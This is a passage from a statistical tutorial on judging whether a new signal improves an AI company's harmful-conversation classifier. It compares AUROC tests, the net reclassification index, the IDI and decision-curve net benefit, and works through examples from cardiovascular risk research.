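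Once a test has shown that the signal adds new information, there is little point in testing whether the true AUROC gain is zero. Pepe and colleagues recommend testing the signal's coefficient once and then estimating the size of the gain. For the first step they favour the Wald test, which divides the coefficient by its standard error. The likelihood ratio test, a common alternative, compares how well the models with and without the signal fit the data.

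The theorem is about true risks, which a fitted model only approximates. The model can miss a real relationship if it has the wrong form, or learn a false one if it is fitted to few cases. In Kerr's simulations, adding a useless marker lowered the AUROC on average. A negative change on held-out data therefore doesn't contradict the theorem. It means that the error from estimating one more weight outweighed any improvement from the added signal.

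### DeLong's test and its proper use

The usual test for a difference between two AUROCs is a method that DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published in 1988. For each positive case, it takes the share of negative cases that score lower, and for each negative case, the share of positive cases that score higher. The spread of these shares gives the standard error of each AUROC. Because both models score the same cases, the method also estimates how much their AUROCs vary together. It then divides the difference in AUROC by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution.

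Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, found that DeLong's test for a difference in AUROC works badly when researchers fit two nested models and test them on the same data. In simulations with 500 patients, they added a useless marker and tested at the 5% level. The likelihood ratio test gave a false positive about 5% of the time, as it should, and DeLong's test at most 0.6% of the time. A test that rejects so rarely also misses real effects. With a useful marker and the strongest baseline they tried, the likelihood ratio test detected the marker in 90.5% of simulations and DeLong's test in 35.9%. They also found the pattern in a published heart disease study, where interleukin 6, a marker of inflammation, was a significant predictor (p = 0.03), but the researchers reported its AUROC gain, from 0.773 to 0.783, as non-significant.

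A useless signal gets a weight close to zero, so the models with and without it produce almost identical scores. *Inferential Methods to Assess the Difference in the Area Under the Curve* (Heller, Seshan and colleagues, 2015) shows that the difference in AUROC then does not follow a normal distribution, even in large samples. DeLong's method also treats the models as fixed, although their weights were estimated from the same cases used to compare them.

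In *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) objected that Vickers and colleagues had misused DeLong's test and then blamed the AUROC. The test is meant for comparing two finished models on data that played no part in fitting them. When Chen and colleagues simulated that situation, its false positive rate was close to 5%. They also pointed out that the Wald and likelihood ratio tests check whether a signal carries new information, while DeLong's test checks whether one finished model ranks cases better than another.

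Their objection is right, and it matters for AI evaluations because they often compare two frozen systems. If the company trained both versions of its classifier before last month, it can use DeLong's test on last month's conversations. Chen and colleagues also found that the recommended alternatives can produce too many false positives. With 16 predictors, 30 positive cases and 60 negative ones, the false positive rate was 10.3% for the likelihood ratio test and 7.8% for the Wald test. Neither test would be reliable with as few flips as HumanEval provides.

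Cross-validation causes the opposite error. Each part of the data serves once as test data and otherwise as training data, so the results from different parts are not independent. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, compared pairs of models with equal expected performance and found that DeLong's test often declared one of them better. The method's false positive rate therefore depends almost entirely on how the researchers divided the data:

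| How the models were fitted and tested | False positive rate of DeLong's test at the 5% level | Simulations by |
|---|---|---|
| Nested models, fitted and tested on the same data | 0.6% or less | Vickers and colleagues |
| Finished models, separate test data | About 5% | Chen and colleagues |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 21% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Ten-fold cross-validation, repeated 30 times | 77% | Zeng and colleagues |

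Ordinary paired t-tests on cross-validation results have the same problem. Zeng and colleagues found that 204 of the 210 studies they examined in leading biomedical journals had used a test that does not correct for it. An evaluator with enough cases can avoid the problem by setting some aside for a single final comparison.

After establishing that a signal adds something, the evaluator still has to decide whether it adds enough. Heller and colleagues propose testing whether the gain exceeds a minimum chosen in advance, such as 0.01, and show how to calculate a confidence interval for the gain. They suggest setting a lower minimum when the baseline is already strong.

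### Whether the AUROC is insensitive

The behaviour of DeLong's test helps explain the complaint, made by Cook and by Pencina and colleagues, that the AUROC is too insensitive to show the value of a good marker. Kerr gives three reasons for the complaint. First, the test's p-values were often too large, which made useful markers look useless. Second, people misjudge the scale, on which an increase of 0.02 is large. Third, it is hard to improve a model that already predicts fairly well, so a small increase may accurately reflect a small improvement.

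The argument about p-values is convincing, as the interleukin 6 example shows. Researchers could have fixed that problem with a different test and kept the AUROC. Kerr's third point is a useful warning against looking for a measure that produces bigger numbers.

But a small change in AUROC can also accompany a valuable change at the threshold a company uses. Suppose a classifier ranks 5 of 100 harmful conversations above 95% of the harmless ones, which is too low to catch them at an FPR of 1%. A new signal moves those five to the top of the ranking and changes nothing else. Each now outranks all of the harmless conversations instead of 95%, so the AUROC rises by only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, while the TPR at an FPR of 1% rises by five percentage points. Conversely, a signal that only reorders conversations far below the blocking threshold can raise the AUROC without changing which conversations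 are blocked.

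## Counting moves between risk categories

The company acts on risk categories, so an evaluator can also check which conversations the new signal moves between logging, review and blocking. A reclassification table shows these moves by cross-tabulating each case's category under the old version with its category under the new one. Pepe and Janes (2011), in *Reporting standards are needed for evaluations of risk reclassification*, credit Cook with the first such table, which pooled all patients.

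A table that combines positive and negative cases shows how many cases changed risk category, but not how many moved in the right direction. Pencina and colleagues point to a model of women's cardiovascular risk in which two extra predictors raised the AUROC only from 0.805 to 0.808, yet about 30% of the women changed category. They proposed separate tables for positive cases, where a move up is an improvement, and negative cases, where a move down is.

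For the company's classifier, the rows give the old version's category and the columns give the new version's:

| 100 harmful conversations | New: logged | New: reviewed | New: blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: logged | 12 | 7 | 1 | 20 |
| Old: reviewed | 3 | 30 | 17 | 50 |
| Old: blocked | 0 | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 15 | 40 | 45 | 100 |

| 9,900 harmless conversations | New: logged | New: reviewed | New: blocked | Total |
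|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: logged | 8,500 | 370 | 30 | 8,900 |
| Old: reviewed | 290 | 580 | 50 | 920 |
| Old: blocked | 10 | 30 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 8,800 | 980 | 120 | 9,900 |

The totals are the category counts the company already had, and the cells show how conversations moved between categories. The new version blocks 15 more harmful conversations because 18 moved into the blocked category from lower ones and 3 moved out of it.

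### From the tables to the NRI

Cells above the diagonal are moves up, and cells below it are moves down. The NRI adds the net share of positive cases that moved up to the net share of negative cases that moved down:

NRI = [P(up | harmful) − P(down | harmful)] + [P(down | harmless) − P(up | harmless)]

Among the harmful conversations, 7 + 1 + 17 = 25 moved up and 3 + 0 + 3 = 6 moved down, so the harmful component is (25 − 6) / 100 = +0.190. Among the harmless ones, 370 + 30 + 50 = 450 moved up and 290 + 10 + 30 = 330 moved down, so the harmless component is (330 − 450) / 9,900 = −0.012. The NRI is their sum, +0.178, which is larger than the 0.121 that Pencina and colleagues found for HDL cholesterol. A reader who saw only the NRI would probably think the signal was a clear success.

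The raw counts look much worse than the NRI. The new version made a net 19 correct moves among harmful conversations and a net 120 wrong moves among harmless ones, so wrong moves outnumber correct ones by 101. The NRI is positive because it divides the 19 by the 100 harmful conversations and the 120 by the 9,900 harmless ones, which makes one harmful conversation count as much as 99 harmless ones. That weighting comes from the prevalence of harmful conversations in the test set, not from a decision by anyone at the company.

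The NRI is the sum of two shares with different denominators and can be as high as 2, so 0.178 does not mean that 17.8% of conversations improved. Kerr and colleagues quote a paper that defined the NRI as the proportion of patients moved to a more appropriate category, and the mistake is still easy to find. *Using Machine Learning to Evaluate the Value of Genetic Liabilities*, a study of high blood pressure in a large British health database, states that a positive NRI means the new model correctly reclassifies more individuals. The company's NRI is positive even though more of its conversations moved the wrong way than the right way.

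The same thing happens with real patients. Kerr and colleagues reanalysed a study of 5,878 participants, 209 of whom went on to have a coronary event, that added a measure of calcium in the coronary arteries to a standard heart disease model. With one cut-off, at a five-year risk of 10%, the NRI was 0.164. Adding calcium correctly moved a net 40 of the people with events above the cut-off, but it also moved up a net 156 of the people without events. The NRI doesn't account for how much worse it is to miss a case than to raise a false alarm, which determines whether detecting 40 more cases justifies 156 more false alarms.

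Weighting the two components by prevalence would give a true net share, −0.020 for the calcium data and −0.010 for the company's classifier. Kerr and colleagues mention this version but recommend reporting the components separately, because the weighted sum still merges two kinds of error with different consequences. Pencina and colleagues reported them separately in their original paper, where nearly all the gain came from the 183 people with heart disease. Of these, 29 moved up and 7 moved down. Of the 3,081 people without heart disease, 173 moved up and 174 moved down.

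With three or more categories, each component also counts moves of different sizes equally. The NRI treats a harmless conversation that goes from logging to blocking the same as one that goes from logging to review, although the user notices only the block. Cook describes a variant that weights each move by the number of categories crossed. It gives 0.186 for the company's data, close to the original NRI of 0.178, because few conversations moved two categories. It still gives a move from logging to review the same weight as a move from review to blocking.

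Pepe and Janes suggest reporting the net change in each category instead. In their example of 10,000 people, the NRI is 17.4%, which they don't find very enlightening. The changes behind it are easier to interpret. Among people with events, the high-risk share rises by 8.4 percentage points and the low-risk share falls by 2.1. Among people without events, the low-risk share rises by 7.1 points and the high-risk share falls by 0.5. For the company, the share of harmful conversations that are blocked rises by 15 points and the share that are only logged falls by 5. The share of harmless conversations that are blocked rises by 0.4 points and the share that are only logged falls by 1.

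### Judging a move by the group's risk

An evaluator can also check whether the observed risk of the cases that moved fits their new category. Cook recommends comparing the observed risk in each cell of the combined table with the old model's predictions, and then with the new model's. If the signal adds information, the old model's predictions should fit these cells badly and the new model's should fit better.

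The two approaches can give different results for the same conversations. The new version moved 67 conversations from review to blocking, and 17 of them (25%) were harmful. The blocking category is for risks of 20% or more, so the new version put the group in the correct category, but the NRI counts 17 of the moves as correct and 50 as wrong. Pencina and colleagues defend this way of counting with a similar example, in which a model moves 100 people into a category above 20% and 25 of them have events. They consider the move an improvement for those 25 but not for the other 75, who should have stayed where they were.

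Taken alone, their argument is too strict, because even a perfectly accurate prediction of 25% looks wrong for three people in four. But the group's risk doesn't show how many harmless conversations the company blocks, so an evaluator needs the counts too. In the company's tables, four of the six groups that moved have an observed risk inside their new category. The 377 conversations that moved from logging to review were 1.9% harmful, just below the range for review. The 31 that moved from logging to blocking were 3.2% harmful, so they belonged in review, although that figure comes from a single harmful conversation.

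### Choosing the categories

The NRI changes with the number and position of the cut-offs, even when the predictions stay the same. The table compares the company's classifier with the calcium study:

| Data | Cut-offs | Positive cases | Negative cases | NRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 2% only (review) | +0.050 | −0.010 | 0.040 |
| Company | 20% only (block) | +0.150 | −0.004 | 0.146 |
| Company | 2% and 20% | +0.190 | −0.012 | 0.178 |
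| Calcium study | 3% only | +0.029 | +0.055 | 0.084 |
| Calcium study | 10% only | +0.191 | −0.027 | 0.164 |
| Calcium study | 3% and 10% | +0.225 | +0.023 | 0.25 |

An engineer who wanted to promote the signal would use both cut-offs, and a sceptic would use only the review cut-off, which gives an NRI less than a quarter as large. In the calcium study, the choice of cut-offs also changes the sign of the component for people without events. With both cut-offs it is positive because more of these people move from medium to low risk than move into high risk, even though the number in the high-risk category rises.

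With a single cut-off, the two components of the NRI are the change in TPR and the change in FPR with its sign reversed. Kerr and colleagues prefer these older names because readers already know what they mean, and they advise against using the NRI with three or more categories.

The evaluator should tie each category to an action and fix the cut-offs before seeing the new version's scores, so that the choice of categories doesn't decide the result. The company's categories meet the first condition because a conversation that crosses a cut-off is handled differently. A cut-off at 10%, in the middle of the review band, would add moves that don't affect how a conversation is handled. Pepe and Janes discuss a review of 51 medical papers that used reclassification methods in the three years after the NRI appeared. Only 27% gave a reason for their categories, and almost half of the papers that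 reported reclassification results did not report whether the models were calibrated.

Where no action exists yet, Cook recommends deriving the cut-off from the relative harm of the two errors. If missing a positive case is t times as bad as a false alarm, and the model is well calibrated, the best cut-off is 1 / (1 + t). A 7.5% risk, which she cites as a suggested starting point for prescribing statins, implies that missing a case is about 12 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. The company's 20% cut-off implies that letting a harmful conversation through is 4 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, and its 2% cut-off implies that missing a harmful conversation is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary review. If managers find those ratios unreasonable, they should change the cut-offs before calculating an NRI.

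A team that has no actions tied to its risk categories and no estimate of how bad each type of error is can use a single cut-off at the prevalence. According to *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, Pencina and colleagues later recommended considering this when the choice of cut-off is not obvious. Its mathematical advantage is that it weights errors the same way the NRI does when it adds its two components. At a prevalence of 1%, both weight a missed case 99 times as heavily as a false alarm.

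But that ratio may be unrelated to the decision. In a large study of women's health that Cook cites, the average ten-year cardiovascular risk was about 3%, and a cut-off at that level would label about 28% of the women high risk. If one case in 2,000 is positive, a cut-off at the prevalence is 0.05%, which implies a ratio of about 2,000 to 1. Few classifiers could give reliable probabilities that low. Many harms that AI companies screen for are about as rare, so a cut-off at the prevalence should be a last resort for them.

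### Probability, severity and effects within a category

These categories are all bands of probability. AI companies also sort harms by severity, so "high risk" can mean either high probability or high severity. One conversation might have a 60% chance of containing mild harassment, and another a 3% chance of containing help with building a weapon. A new signal can change the classifier's output and so move a conversation to another probability band, but it can't change the severity, which depends on what the conversation contains.

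The evaluator should split the harmful conversations by severity, using labels from reviewers who have not seen the scores, and give the TPR for each level before and after the addition. Suppose 10 of the company's 100 harmful conversations are severe. The old version might block 5 severe conversations and 25 of the other 90, while the new version blocks 4 and 41. Total blocks would rise from 30 to 45, but the new version would block one fewer of the severe conversations, which matter most. One lost block among ten is weak evidence of a real decline, so the report should give the counts as well as the rates. Harmless conversations have no severity, so the same FPR applies at every level. If the company wants to block conversations at a 2% predicted probability of weapons help but only at 20% for harassment, it needs a separate predicted probability and a separate pair of tables for each kind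 of harm.

An NRI calculated within one probability band also needs care because it can be much larger than the full NRI. The company might think the signal is most useful for borderline cases and calculate an NRI only for conversations that the old version sent to review. Of the 50 harmful conversations in that band, 17 moved up and 3 moved down (+0.280). Of the 920 harmless ones, 290 moved down and 50 moved up (+0.261). The NRI for the review band is 0.541, three times the full value, and its harmless component is now positive.

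The calculation leaves out every conversation that entered the band, including 370 harmless ones that the new version moved up from logging. This can make even a signal that shuffles conversations at random look good. Suppose 17 harmful conversations move from review to blocking while 17 others move from blocking to review, and 3 move from review to logging while 3 others move from logging to review. Nothing has improved, but counting only the conversations that started in review gives 17 correct moves and 3 wrong ones. Cook warns that an NRI for the middle group alone can be large and statistically significant when the marker does nothing. A correction exists, but it requires data on every category. A simpler way to show effects within a band is to print the two full tables, whose rows show where the conversations from each old category went.

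### Measures that need no categories

Pencina and two co-authors extended the NRI in 2011 so that it no longer needed cut-offs. Their category-free NRI, also known as the continuous NRI, counts every increase in predicted risk as a move up and every decrease as a move down, however small:

Category-free NRI = [P(risk rises | positive) − P(risk falls | positive)] + [P(risk falls | negative) − P(risk rises | negative)]

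A rough calculation of the company's category-free NRI gives each conversation the observed risk of its category. For logged conversations, that risk is 0.22% in the old version and 0.17% in the new one, so the 8,500 harmless conversations that stayed in logging each count as a correct move down. For reviewed conversations, the risk falls from 5.2% to 3.9%, and for blocked ones it is unchanged. The harmless component becomes +0.905. The harmful component becomes −0.230, because 42 harmful conversations that stayed in logging or review have a slightly lower risk in the new version. The category-free NRI is 0.675, nearly four times the NRI with categories, and both components have changed sign, although the company's decisions are the same in both calculations. Using the raw scores would give a different figure, but small changes can dominate in real data too. In the calcium study, the new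 risk was within 1% of the old one for 52.8% of the people without events.

Kerr and colleagues also show that the category-free NRI can stay the same while the actual improvement shrinks to almost nothing. They simulated a marker with a fixed relationship to the outcome and added it to baselines with AUROCs from 0.5 to 0.99. The better the baseline, the less the marker improved the ROC curve, but the category-free NRI was 0.622 every time. Under their formula, the signal with an AUROC of 0.70 in the discussion of baselines has a category-free NRI of about 0.58 over all three baselines, even though it added less to the AUROC as the baseline improved. The measure describes how strongly a signal is associated with the outcome once the baseline is known, not how much better the new system predicts. Cook adds that the measure can behave erratically when the new marker isn't normally distributed,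 which is the case for many AI signals.

The IDI takes account of the size of each change. Pencina and colleagues derived it from the NRI by making the categories so narrow that every case has its own, then replacing each move of +1 or −1 with the actual difference in predicted risk:

IDI = (mean new risk − mean old risk, positive cases) − (mean new risk − mean old risk, negative cases)

The IDI equals the increase in the gap between the mean predicted risks of harmful and harmless conversations, and it can also be read as an average over thresholds. A conversation with a predicted risk of 0.3 is above 30% of the thresholds between 0 and 1. The mean predicted risk of the harmful conversations is therefore the TPR averaged over all thresholds, and the mean for the harmless ones is the average FPR. The IDI is the gain in average TPR minus the increase in average FPR.

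If we again assign each conversation its category's observed risk, the mean risk rises from 0.108 to 0.139 for harmful conversations and falls from 0.0090 to 0.0087 for harmless ones. The gap between the two means grows from 0.099 to 0.130, so the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI) is 0.031. The company could also call this a 31% increase, and the relative figure is tempting because the IDI is often very small (it was 0.009 for HDL cholesterol). Cook notes that the IDI's values depend on how common the outcome is and are difficult to interpret. The IDI also weights all thresholds equally, so four-fifths of the weight goes to thresholds above the company's highest cut-off.

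### Why a useless signal can score well

The strongest evidence against the NRI comes from tests on markers known to be useless. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Index*, used a published simulated dataset of 10,000 people, with a baseline risk score, one informative marker and four markers unrelated to the outcome. They fitted models to data from 419 randomly chosen people and tested them on the other 9,581.

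| Added to the baseline score | Change in AUROC | Category-free NRI | NRI with one cut-off at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One informative marker | +0.034 | 0.690 | 0.065 |
| Four useless markers | −0.012 | 0.129 | 0.023 |

All six results had p-values below 0.001. The four useless markers only added noise to the predictions. The fall in AUROC correctly showed that they had made the model worse, but both versions of the NRI indicated an improvement. When Pepe and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100 different random splits, the useless markers produced a significantly positive category-free NRI in 62% of the test sets and a significantly positive NRI with one cut-off in 82%. The change in AUROC was never significantly positive.

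A large test set does not fix this, because the problem is in how the NRI scores predictions. A measure is a proper scoring rule if, on average, nobody can improve their score by reporting a probability other than the true one. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), has this property. *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)* attributes the false gains to the NRI's lack of this property, which Hilden and Gerds had pointed out. A model with distorted probabilities can therefore score better than one that reports the true probabilities.

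The company's old classifier shows how easily this can happen. In the table below, someone changes its probabilities without adding information or reordering the conversations. The last two rows again assign each conversation the observed risk of its category.

| Change to the old version's probabilities | Measure | Apparent gain | Gain from the real signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise every risk of 2% or more to at least 20% | NRI, block cut-off | 0.407 | 0.146 |
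| Nudge risks of 2% or more up, and lower ones down | Category-free NRI | 1.398 | 0.675 |
| Double every risk | IDI | 0.099 | 0.031 |

In each case, the distorted version of the old classifier appears to gain at least twice as much as the version with the real signal. The distortion would leave the AUROC unchanged and make the Brier score worse. In the first case, the company would block 80 harmful conversations instead of 30, but also 1,000 harmless ones instead of 80. The NRI still rises because it gives each harmful conversation the weight of 99 harmless ones, while the 20% cut-off implies a weight of 4. In the second case, nearly every change counts as correct because harmful conversations are mostly in the group nudged up and harmless ones mostly in the group nudged down.

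Hilden and Gerds (2014), in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*, describe this as a difference in kind between the measures, because people can inflate the NRI and the IDI, accidentally or deliberately, but not the AUROC or the Brier score. Accidental inflation is probably more common. A model fitted to few cases picks up chance patterns in useless signals and makes predictions that are too extreme. In the experiment by Pepe and colleagues, adding the four useless markers raised the weight on the baseline score from 2.03 to 2.09. Compared with everyone else's, this tends to raise the predicted risks of people with high baseline scores, who were already the most likely to have events. This resembles the nudge in the table, so it probably explains part of the false gain.

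Developers often train AI classifiers on data in which harmful cases are far more frequent than in deployment, so the raw probabilities are too high until someone recalibrates them. If engineers have recalibrated the old version but not the new one, the NRI and the IDI can both show a large gain that doesn't come from the new signal.

### The defence, and Cook's conditions

Pencina and colleagues anticipated some of this. They wrote that an increase in AUROC should remain the first criterion and that evaluators must check calibration whenever they add a marker. They also noted that miscalibration can affect the IDI and suggested multiplying the predicted probabilities by the ratio of the observed event rate to the mean predicted risk, which would undo the doubling in the table. For the NRI, they mainly argued that it suits decisions that depend on a cut-off and that it showed the value of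 HDL cholesterol when the AUROC did not.

The HDL example is weaker than it looks, because researchers did not need a new measure to detect HDL's contribution. Its coefficient was highly significant (p < 0.001). The AUROC gain missed significance (p = 0.092), but that result came from DeLong's test, again applied to nested models on the data used to fit them. Researchers did still need something besides the AUROC to show what HDL changed at a cut-off.

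Leening and colleagues, including Pencina, replied to Hilden and Gerds in 2014, in an exchange summarized in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*. Leening's group argued that maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a risk model, makes the mean predicted risk equal to the observed rate, so the badly calibrated models in Hilden and Gerds's example would not arise. They also repeated that evaluators should make sure models are calibrated before judging a marker. Cook reports that the group also suggested recalibrating both models on the new population when the aim is to measure what one marker contributes to discrimination.

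Recalibration is good advice and would remove the larger distortions, but the argument about maximum likelihood doesn't refute the critics' objection. Pepe and colleagues fitted logistic regressions, for which maximum likelihood is the standard method, and still got false gains on new data. Predictions with a correct mean can also be too high for some cases and too low for others. The nudge in the table can keep the mean risk at exactly 1% and be too small for any calibration test to detect, yet it produces a category-free NRI of 1.398. Calibration checks can therefore make an NRI with fixed categories reasonably safe, but not a category-free one.

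Significance tests for the NRI are also unreliable. Janes, Li and Pepe (2014), in *Net risk reclassification p values*, found that the NRI led to a false positive conclusion in 63.0% of training datasets and 18.8% to 34.4% of test datasets, against about 5% for the likelihood ratio test. They called for an end to p-values for the NRI. Kerr and colleagues also found that the published variance formula can give intervals that are too narrow. They recommend the bootstrap, which redraws the cases at random many times and recalculates the measure on each draw. In the calcium study, the interval for the component for people with events at the 10% cut-off was 0.125 to 0.258 with the formula and 0.097 to 0.286 with the bootstrap.

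If the company trained both versions before collecting the test conversations, it can treat them as finished models and calculate an interval for each component from the counts. The harmful component is 0.190, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.29. The harmless component is −0.012, with an interval of about −0.018 to −0.007. Both intervals exclude zero, so the data are good evidence of an improvement for harmful conversations and a deterioration for harmless ones. A single p-value for the sum would show a significant gain but not the deterioration.

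The critics and defenders both want calibrated models, meaningful cut-offs and separate results for positive and negative cases. They disagree mainly about whether to publish the sum of those two results. Kerr and colleagues would replace the sum with the change in net benefit, a single number that explicitly weights one type of error against the other.

Cook recommends choosing measures according to the data and the decision. She would start with a likelihood-based test of whether the marker adds information, then check the calibration and discrimination of both models. If relevant risk categories exist, she would report the reclassification table, check calibration within its cells and calculate the NRI by category. If they don't, she would first try to derive cut-offs by weighing the consequences of errors. She allows the IDI as a supplementary measure when the models are well calibrated,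 warns that the category-free NRI may mislead, and suggests a decision analysis when a model will guide treatment. All these results should come from data not used to fit or select the models.

Few studies report discrimination, calibration, reclassification and net benefit together. *Blood-based biomarkers and major adverse cardiac events after percutaneous coronary intervention* systematically reviews studies of blood markers in patients who have had a blocked heart artery opened. Very few of those studies reported any of the four, and none reported all of them.

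## Weighing missed harms against false alarms

The NRI's 99-to-1 weighting of harmful over harmless conversations comes from the prevalence in the test set, whereas net benefit uses the weighting the company accepted when it set its thresholds. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, cite an 1884 article by C. S. Peirce for the idea. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, used the idea to build a method for evaluating medical prediction models. They started from the observation that the risk at which a patient would opt for treatment shows how that patient weighs a needless treatment against a missed disease.

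### From a threshold to a net benefit

Let B be the benefit of acting on a harmful conversation and C the damage done by acting on a harmless one. If a conversation has probability p of being harmful, acting on it has an expected benefit of pB and an expected damage of (1 − p)C. The company should act when the expected benefit is at least as large as the expected damage. The two are equal when p is at the threshold t, so tB = (1 − t)C and C/B = t/(1 − t). As stated earlier, a false alarm therefore counts 1/4 as much as a caught harm at the 20% threshold and 1/49 as much at the 2% threshold.

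The total value of the company's decisions is B for each true positive (TP) minus C for each false positive (FP). Dividing by B and by the number of conversations n gives:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

The unit is true positives per conversation. The table multiplies it by 10,000 to match the test set:

| Policy | Net benefit at 2% (review or block) | Net benefit at 20% (block) |
|---|---|---|
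| Flag none | 0 | 0 |
| Flag all | −102.0 | −2,375.0 |
| Old version | 59.6 | 10.0 |
| New version | 62.6 | 15.0 |
| Gain from the new signal | 3.0 | 5.0 |

At 20%, the new version has 15 more true positives and 40 more false positives, so it gains 15 − 40/4 = 5.0. That is worth as much as blocking five more harmful conversations without blocking any more harmless ones. At 2%, it has 5 more true positives and 100 more false positives and gains 5 − 100/49 = 3.0.

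An evaluator can also express the gain as false alarms avoided by dividing it by the threshold odds. The gain at the 2% threshold is equivalent to 145 fewer needless reviews with no change in the harms caught. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, recommend this version when the usual practice is to act on everyone, as when urologists routinely biopsy every man with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen. In the guide's invented example, using a model at a 10% threshold is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing a high-grade cancer.

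The gain depends on the weight given to a false alarm relative to a missed harm, so it helps to report the break-even weight. At the review threshold, the new version makes 20 extra false alarms for each extra harm it catches, so its gain disappears once a false alarm counts for more than 1/20 of a missed harm. The company's threshold implies a weight of 1/49, which leaves a comfortable margin. At the blocking threshold, the break-even weight is 15/40, or 3/8, and the company's threshold implies 1/4. The gain is larger there, but the margin is much thinner.

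The benefit B also depends on how well the action works. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 10%, and the two events are equally harmful, only patients with at least a 10% risk should take it. If it cuts the risk by 20%, the threshold falls to 5%. Suppose the company set its blocking threshold on the assumption that blocking always prevents the harm, and then finds that half of the blocked users rephrase their request and succeed. This halves the benefit of blocking a harmful request, so the harm of a false alarm is now half that benefit. With the threshold left at 20%, the signal's gain becomes 15 − 40/2 = −5.0, so adding the signal now does more harm than good, even though the classifier's predictions haven't changed.

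The test set is also too small to establish either gain. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the moves in the reclassification tables, are about −5 to 15 for the gain at blocking and about −4 to 9 for the gain at review. Vickers and colleagues argue that someone who has to choose should take the option with the highest expected value even if the difference isn't statistically significant. For example, a commuter whose records show average journeys of 30 minutes on one bus route and 35 on another should take the first. They accept that confidence intervals can help decide whether to do more research. The company could reasonably switch to the new version on this evidence, but it couldn't claim to have shown that the signal helps.

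Running the signal may also cost money. A gain of 5.0 per 10,000 conversations means one net true positive for every 2,000 conversations scored. If the company wouldn't pay to run the signal 2,000 times to catch one harmful conversation, the gain at blocking alone doesn't justify the signal.

### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually with two reference lines. "Flag none" is flat at zero because it has no true or false positives. "Flag all" starts at the prevalence when the threshold is zero, falls as false alarms are given more weight, and crosses zero where the threshold equals the prevalence. Both of the company's thresholds are above its prevalence of 1%, so flagging nothing beats flagging everything, and a classifier is useful only if its net benefit is above zero.

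The highest possible net benefit equals the prevalence, which a classifier reaches by catching every harm with no false alarms. Kerr and colleagues therefore suggest dividing net benefit by the prevalence. At the blocking threshold, this gives 10% for the old version and 15% for the new one. The new version has a TPR of 45%, but its false alarms reduce its net benefit to that of a system that blocks 15% of harmful conversations and no harmless ones.

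To compare two versions, the reader picks a threshold and measures the vertical distance between their curves. If the new version's curve is higher at every plausible threshold, people who weigh missed harms and false alarms differently can still agree to use it. If the curves cross, the better version depends on how the reader weighs the two errors.

A decision curve can't show which threshold to use. Kerr and colleagues point out that it can be drawn from predicted risks and outcomes alone, which contain no information about benefits or downsides. The curve typically falls from left to right, so choosing its highest point gives a very low threshold, while choosing the widest gap between the model and the simple policies usually gives a high one. The new signal adds more at 20% than at 2%, but that doesn't justify the company reviewing conversations only at 20% or above.

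Net benefit also falls when predicted risks are wrong. The distortion that improved the old version's NRI, raising every risk of 2% or more to at least 20%, cuts that version's net benefit from 10.0 to 80 − 1,000/4 = −170.

In *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025, revised 2026), Millard, Sperrin and colleagues propose an extra curve that shows how much of the shortfall recalibration could recover. For each cost ratio, the evaluator tries every possible cut-off on the scores and plots the highest net benefit. Their example is a simulated model in which 20% of cases are positive. Scores are normally distributed around 0.6 for positive cases and 0.4 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The model has an AUROC of 0.88, but at a 30% threshold it flags about 80% of the negative cases and its net benefit is −0.075, which is worse than flagging nothing. Moving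 the cut-off to a score of 0.54, with the costs unchanged, raises the net benefit to about 0.097.

An evaluator should draw this upper curve for both versions. If a new signal's gain disappears when both versions use their best cut-offs, the gain came from calibration, and recalibrating the old version would have taken less work. The upper curve somewhat overstates performance, because the evaluator picks each cut-off using the same data that measure the result.

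### Cost curves

Computer scientists developed a similar plot, the cost curve, which shows loss instead of benefit. Millard and colleagues compare decision curves with one type, the Brier curve, which also sets the threshold from the relative costs of the two errors:

Loss = 2 × [(1 − t) × FN/n + t × FP/n]

FN is the number of false negatives, or missed harms. At any single threshold, the version with the higher net benefit has the lower loss, so the two plots lead to the same choice. The loss per 10,000 conversations falls from 79.2 to 73.4 at the company's review threshold and from 144 to 136 at its blocking threshold.

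Zero net benefit means doing as well as flagging nothing, while zero loss means making no errors. Millard and colleagues suggest that perfect prediction is a suitable baseline for automation, such as sorting research papers that human reviewers would otherwise sort by hand.

The two plots also differ in how much larger they show the gain at blocking to be than the gain at review. It is 1.7 times as large in net benefit, but only 1.4 times as large when measured by the fall in loss on the Brier curve. Net benefit gives a caught harm the same value at every threshold, whereas the Brier curve fixes the sum of the costs of a missed harm and a false alarm, so a missed harm counts for less as the threshold rises. Millard and colleagues find that each assumption holds only in special cases, and they advise working out the costs for the actual decision.

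Suppose a needless review costs the company $2, and blocking a harmless conversation instead of reviewing it costs another $50. The company's thresholds then imply that reviewing a harmful conversation is worth $98 and that blocking it is worth another $200. The new signal gains 5 × $98 − 100 × $2 = $290 from review decisions and 15 × $200 − 40 × $50 = $1,000 from blocking decisions. Because both gains are in dollars, they can be added, for a total of $1,290 per 10,000 conversations.

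The Brier score is the area under a Brier curve, so it averages the loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Assel and colleagues argue that it does not measure a model's clinical utility. It would also be a poor guide for the company because, like the IDI, it gives most of its weight to thresholds the company never uses.

### Thresholds in real guardrails

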